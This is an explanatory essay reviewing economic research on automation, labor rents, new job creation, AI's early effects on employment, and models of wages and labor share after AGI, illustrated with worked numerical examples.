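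The Tax Foundation adds that people freed from a supermarket checkout can do something else useful. The main question is whether they do, and the estimate of six million jobs relies on a model to answer it rather than on observations of an actual reform.

### Did firms automate the well-paid jobs?

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) give more direct evidence on rents in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and country of birth, and compare each group's wages in 1980 and 2016. To estimate how many tasks each group lost, they use the fall in labor's share in the industries where its members did routine work. They count only the part of the fall that robots, software and specialized machinery can account for. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks.

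If firms prefer to automate jobs that pay rents, the better-paid members of a group should lose more than the worst-paid, who have no rents to lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo find this pattern. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 percent among its lower earners and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Wages at the very top fell by about as much as at the bottom, probably because machines could not yet do some of the best jobs.

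Some jobs pay well because they are unpleasant, and replacing people in those jobs is not wasteful. Adjusting wages for job quality, using answers from a 1977 survey, lowered the estimated rent in automated jobs from 37 to 28 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at quitting, since people tend to stay in jobs that pay rents, and found that automation had moved workers from jobs people seldom quit to jobs they quit more often. Estimates of the rent range from 19 to 45 percent across the various methods, with a central estimate of 35 percent.

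A rent of that size can offset most of the benefit of automation. Suppose a job pays \$135 a day and the worker could earn \$100 elsewhere. A machine that does the job 30 percent more cheaply saves the firm \$40.50, but the worker loses \$35, or about 86 percent of the saving, so society gains only \$5.50. In their full model, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity (output relative to all the labor and capital used) by 3 percent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 2.7 percentage points of that gain. Average real wages rose 0.5 percent instead of 4.5 percent, and wages for men without a college degree fell 8 percent. With a rent of 20 percent, automation would still have lost 60 percent of its productivity gain, and with a rent of 50 percent it would have made the economy less productive.

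These productivity figures are less certain than the finding about wages. The 30 percent saving is an estimate for industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry because they lack data on other technologies. If the machine in the example instead halved the cost of the job, society would keep \$32.50 of a \$67.50 saving, or nearly half.

Rents also explain little of the slowdown that the chapter started from. A loss of 2.7 percent over 36 years is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.4 points. The two measures of productivity differ, but not by enough to account for that gap. If excessive automation did more damage, it must have done so by drawing research away from better inventions, and nobody has a comparable estimate of that effect.

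Independent evidence supports the assumption that expensive labor encourages automation. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked American factories to records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021 and compared similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average, for example from 50 factories in a thousand to 54. Fortune (2026) reports that the result held after controlling for firm size, age, industry and right-to-work laws. The study shows that firms respond to wages, but not that the resulting automation was excessive.

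### Should anyone slow or redirect automation?

Several contributors to the volume drew the opposite lesson from weak productivity. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, wrote, "We need more artificial intelligence." The volume's editors, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, later objected to steering AI away from automation. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), they argue that automating one person's task can make another person more capable. Charter's *A Hidden Upside of AI Automation*, an interview with Gans, explains that if AI takes over a task that requires a rare skill, less-skilled workers may be able to do the rest of the job. For example, software that diagnoses an illness might let a nurse provide a treatment that used to require a doctor.

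The chapter's model can represent this as a rise in the threshold $S$. In the earlier example, raising $S$ from 0.70 to 0.71 gives low-skill workers another 1 percent of all tasks and narrows the wage gap by about 6.5 percent, roughly twice as much as automating 1 percent of tasks at the bottom widened it. The doctor loses in this case, and doctors' high pay may include a rent, so the editors' argument is stronger on inequality than on efficiency. They support it with a formal model and examples but do not estimate how often automation works this way. Between 1980 and 2016, automation mostly took tasks from people without much education.

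Brookings' longer version, *The Turing Transformation*, adds that it is difficult to tell whether a given technology automates work or augments workers, and that its effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks it takes than on this distinction. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu argues that governments have to try to regulate AI and redirect AI research, because he expects competition alone to leave the harms in place and sometimes make them worse.

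A government can cut the tax on labor or end a subsidy for equipment without deciding which machines replace people. But these changes would not protect the job of the worker who earns \$120 and could produce \$100 elsewhere, because taxes did not create that gap. To protect such jobs, the government would have to tax particular kinds of automation or subsidize particular kinds of work. Officials would then need to know which machines displace people, how much those people could earn elsewhere, and whether their high pay was a rent or compensation for unpleasant work.

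## Does the argument hold up against later evidence and more capable AI?

Displacement and reinstatement are easy to define in the model but hard to observe, because no statistical agency counts tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated both from American industry accounts. They started from the wage bill, meaning everything employers pay workers, which equals output times labor's share. They divided its growth into four parts: higher output, shifts of activity between industries with different labor shares, substitution between labor and capital as their prices change, and a remainder. They read the remainder as a change in which tasks people do. For each industry,

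$$\text{change in task content}=\%\,\text{change in labor share}-\text{substitution effect}$$

Suppose labor's share of an industry's income falls by 5 percent, and changes in wages and machine prices explain 1 point of that. The other 4 points count as displacement. If labor's share rises by more than these changes can explain, the excess counts as reinstatement.

| Percent per year, United States | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
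|---|---|---|
| Growth of wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Growth of output per person | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Displacement and reinstatement almost exactly canceled out in the first period. In the second, displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35 percentage points a year, which reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over three decades. But slower output growth explains most of the slowdown in wage bill growth, accounting for 0.86 of the 1.17 percentage point decline.

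The method measures displacement as a remainder, so it includes whatever the other terms miss. If firms in an industry gain market power and raise their prices, labor's share may fall from 60 to 57 percent without any new machines, and the method will count this as 5 percent displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that changes in markups, or in employers' power over wages, would distort their estimates. Moving tasks abroad also looks like automation in the estimates. They also assume that an industry does not both automate and create new tasks within the same five years. If an industry automates 3 percent of its tasks and adds 2 percent in new ones during that time, the method shows 1 percent displacement and no reinstatement, so it tends to understate both.

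Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the remainder, which they attribute to technology, against other data. It moved against labor in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and toward labor in industries with more new occupations. They also calculated that explaining labor shares without a change in tasks would require productivity gains several times larger than those on record. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on how much of the remainder technology actually caused.

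### Counting new work

New tasks often bring new job titles, which researchers can count. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index the Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people report. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940.

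They also matched the text of patents to occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled what workers in an occupation do, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. This supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's decision to treat automation and new tasks as separate forces, and it is evidence against the idea that automation itself creates work to replace what it eliminates. Before 1980, many of the new titles were in factories and offices. Since then, they have appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services.

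The 60 percent figure is imputed from the share of each occupation's titles that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers are assumed to hold them. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead used what individual people wrote on census forms. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. Imputation would have put the figure at about a third.

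That matters for the chapter, where Acemoglu and Restrepo credited new tasks and job titles with about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2010. *Automation and New Tasks* states more carefully that about half of the growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations where titles or tasks had changed. Such an occupation may add 100,000 workers, only a few thousand of whom do anything new. American employment nearly doubled between 1970 and the 2010s, so 18.3 percent of the later workforce equals somewhat more than a third of the added jobs. Even that slightly overstates the contribution of new work, since some of these people would otherwise have had jobs with older titles. The contribution is still large enough to matter, but half was probably too high an estimate.

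According to the 2026 paper, workers under 30 and those with more education are the most likely to hold new job titles. Within the same occupation, industry and county, new work pays about 1.8 percent more than comparable older work, and about 3.8 percent more if the title is linked to a new technology. The premium is largest for the newest titles and absent for those from the 1970s, which would make sense if it rewards scarce skills that other people eventually learn.

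### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI's effect on employment across whole economies is still hard to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports the same result from an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab. The Dallas Fed calculated that even if every job missing among young workers in the most exposed occupations had meant one more unemployed person, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point.

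The effect on people starting their careers looks much larger. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a Stanford study of payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026, also finds no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. It fell by about 11 percent in more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. The study finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

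The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls these patterns descriptive, and they may have causes other than AI. Critics' explanations include interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, 2026). Some of the deterioration in AI-exposed jobs may also predate ChatGPT, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests.

The best answer to the critics comes from Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which followed 5,414 multinational firms as some of them adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. These firms employ 38 percent of American programmers. They review their software purchases on schedules set before Copilot existed, so the timing of a review can lead a firm to adopt it for reasons unrelated to hiring plans. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29 percent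 lower after a year, but departures and total technical staff did not change measurably. Hiring can fall this much with little effect on total staff because if a firm normally hires 3 percent of its technical staff each quarter, a 29 percent cut in hiring reduces that staff by less than 1 percent per quarter.

Studies disagree about whether AI has affected wages more than employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, find that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford study finds that employment adjusted more than base pay. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives a reason to doubt Edlich and Slok's wage result. It also finds that wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations, by 6.5 percentage points across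 the range of exposure, but a gap of 3.9 points had already opened between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT. The Stanford study's payroll evidence on young workers is more convincing than the wage result.

None of this work establishes how AI has affected labor's share of income. In the United States, that share fell by about a tenth between 2000 and 2020, and most of the fall came before generative AI existed.

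These studies also cannot detect reinstatement. They group workers by existing occupation and score each occupation by how much of its current work AI can do. A programmer who now spends the day supervising AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks on their own) is still a software developer in the payroll records. The census list of new job titles ends in 2018. Raymond and Dillon come closest to detecting reinstatement. They find that firms shifted demand toward experienced workers and toward roles that combine some coding with broader design. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies the chapter's categories to data on AI in 41 countries, separating a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in task content for each type of worker. But the change in task content is the net result of tasks lost and tasks gained, so it does not measure reinstatement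 separately.

Evidence from the AI era gives some support to the theory's claim that automation displaces workers, but its claim that new tasks reinstate them has hardly been tested. If young people are usually the first to take up new kinds of work, fewer entry-level jobs could also slow reinstatement, though nobody has shown that this is happening.

### When AI can do the new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimism about new tasks depended on the premise that machines couldn't do complex reasoning, judgment or abstract problem-solving. That premise no longer holds for abstract problem-solving. By July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal scores on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires original proofs.

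The chapter's equations still hold, but its assumption that labor does the new tasks fails. In the earlier example, new tasks brought labor's share back from 59 to 60 percent. If AI does the new task from the day it appears, one machine task replaces another, so the economy gets richer but labor's share stays at 59 percent, with no reinstatement.

People could also keep new tasks for a while and then lose them. In the chapter's model, if new tasks arrive at a steady rate $g$ and machines take over each one after $T$ years, labor's share settles at

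$$N-I=g\,T$$

If 1 percent of tasks are new each year and each is automated after 60 years, people do 60 percent of the work. If AI shortens that delay to 10 years, their share eventually drops to 10 percent, unless new tasks arrive six times as fast. AI can therefore undermine the chapter's remedy, the creation of new tasks for people, by learning new work quickly, even if it can't do everything.

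However, AI may be able to do a task without being the cheapest way to do it. Computing power is limited, so a firm may leave a task to people because the computers are worth more elsewhere. Restrepo built a new model around this point.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. AGI here means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute. (Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.) The amount $X$ of any kind of work that gets done is

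$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is human work, $Q$ is the compute devoted to the task and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The first is bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science. If the economy keeps growing but the amount of bottleneck work doesn't, the price of that work rises without limit. The second is supplementary work, which is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it became worthwhile to use compute for the task. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

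At that point people compete with compute, and their wages depend on how much compute their work saves. Suppose replacing a worker takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could produce \$500 of output a year in its best use. The worker can earn at most \$50,000 a year, because at any higher wage an employer would use the compute instead. People who do supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn less than this ceiling, because firms would automate their work too if they earned more.

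If $H$ is the value of all human work measured in compute, and AI takes part in every task, then

$$\text{labor share}=\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

If human work is worth 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, labor receives 50 percent of income. If machines supply 900 units, labor receives 10 percent. Labor's share approaches zero as compute grows because nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of computers, though nobody's wage has to fall.

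How soon this would happen depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Restrepo uses estimates of $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain and about $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers together. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take between 8,000 and 8 million times today's computing power. If computing power doubled every year, that would take between 13 and 23 years. But an AI may be able to do a person's job with fewer operations than the person's brain performs, so computers could match human work much earlier.

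### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn the old wages. If those wages were higher than what they contribute to the AI economy, competition would already have led them to move. Workers as a group must therefore contribute, and earn, at least as much as before.

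The proof compares the future with an economy that has no compute, not with today's economy. An example with the same numbers shows why that matters. Suppose output depends equally on two bottleneck tasks, so that $Y=\sqrt{X_1X_2}$, and one unit of compute does as much of either task as one unit of human work. People supply 100 units of work, and machines supply 900 units of compute.

| | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
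|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Machines can do one task | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Machines can do both tasks | 500 | 50 | 10% |

Workers in the last row earn no less than they would in a world without computers, as the theorem implies. But they earn two-thirds less than they did just before machines could do the second task, when the scarcity of that task kept their pay high. Restrepo shows the same result more generally. When compute is plentiful and progress in algorithms limits the pace of automation, automating the last task open to a group of workers always lowers their wage. When compute is the scarce factor, total wages rise throughout, and the adjustment is smoother.

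Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the corresponding objection in *Discussion*, their comment on the chapter. They accept that workers in the model would gain from moving from no automation to full automation, but doubt that they would gain from moving there from today's partial automation. They add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute. Both points seem right, and the first alone makes "average wages will be higher" a poor summary of what today's workers can expect.

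They also object to the premises. Sport is valuable because people compete in it, so perhaps no amount of compute could replace an athlete, although they show that growth could continue without automating such work. Minerals or other scarce materials could limit output even if AI replaced all labor. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell makes a related point about wages, that a powerful AI economy could use up the resources people would need to work on their own. He still saw about a 70 percent chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI. Restrepo admits that the proof fails if other finite resources matter, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too.

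Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow so easily. Annual improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, and they cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. They also cited the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as of August 2025, 16 percent, as a sign that AGI might be far off, but that evidence is now outdated. Their argument about cost holds up better, since a firm will keep its workers as long as replacing them costs more than employing them.

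### Where the two authors went next

Acemoglu has stayed much closer to the 2018 argument. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he used the task framework to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. The gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI takes over or assists, multiplied by the average cost saving:

$$0.046\times0.144\approx0.0066$$

The estimated productivity gain is 0.66 percent over the whole decade. The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs came from studies of early language models and computer vision. If AI did a fifth of all work at half the cost, the same formula would give a gain of 10 percent. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science.

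Acemoglu has more recently put less weight on AI's limits and more on how firms choose to use it. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call AI's capacity to automate work "substantial" but consider its potential to extend human judgment and enable new tasks to be equally transformative, and underused. They blame firms' incentives and an ideology that favors automation, and consider nine policy directions, including tax reform and protection for workers' expertise. They keep the chapter's remedy and its worry about excessive automation. Their argument also depends on people retaining an advantage in at least some of the new tasks for long enough to earn a living from them.

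Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat that condition as an open question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can perform increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. In the chapter's notation, the question is whether $I$ can catch up with $N$. Acemoglu and Restrepo had assumed that it would not in the foreseeable future.

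Economists studying advanced AI have kept the task framework but debated what work will be left for people. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, surveyed the evidence on earlier technologies and found wide qualitative support for task models. His *We Won't be Missed*, forthcoming in a new NBER volume on transformative AI, cites the 2019 chapter as complementary work. It keeps the division of work between people and machines but does not rely on new tasks to restore labor's share, since AGI could do those too. Restrepo's proposals therefore concern the ownership of machines. He suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.
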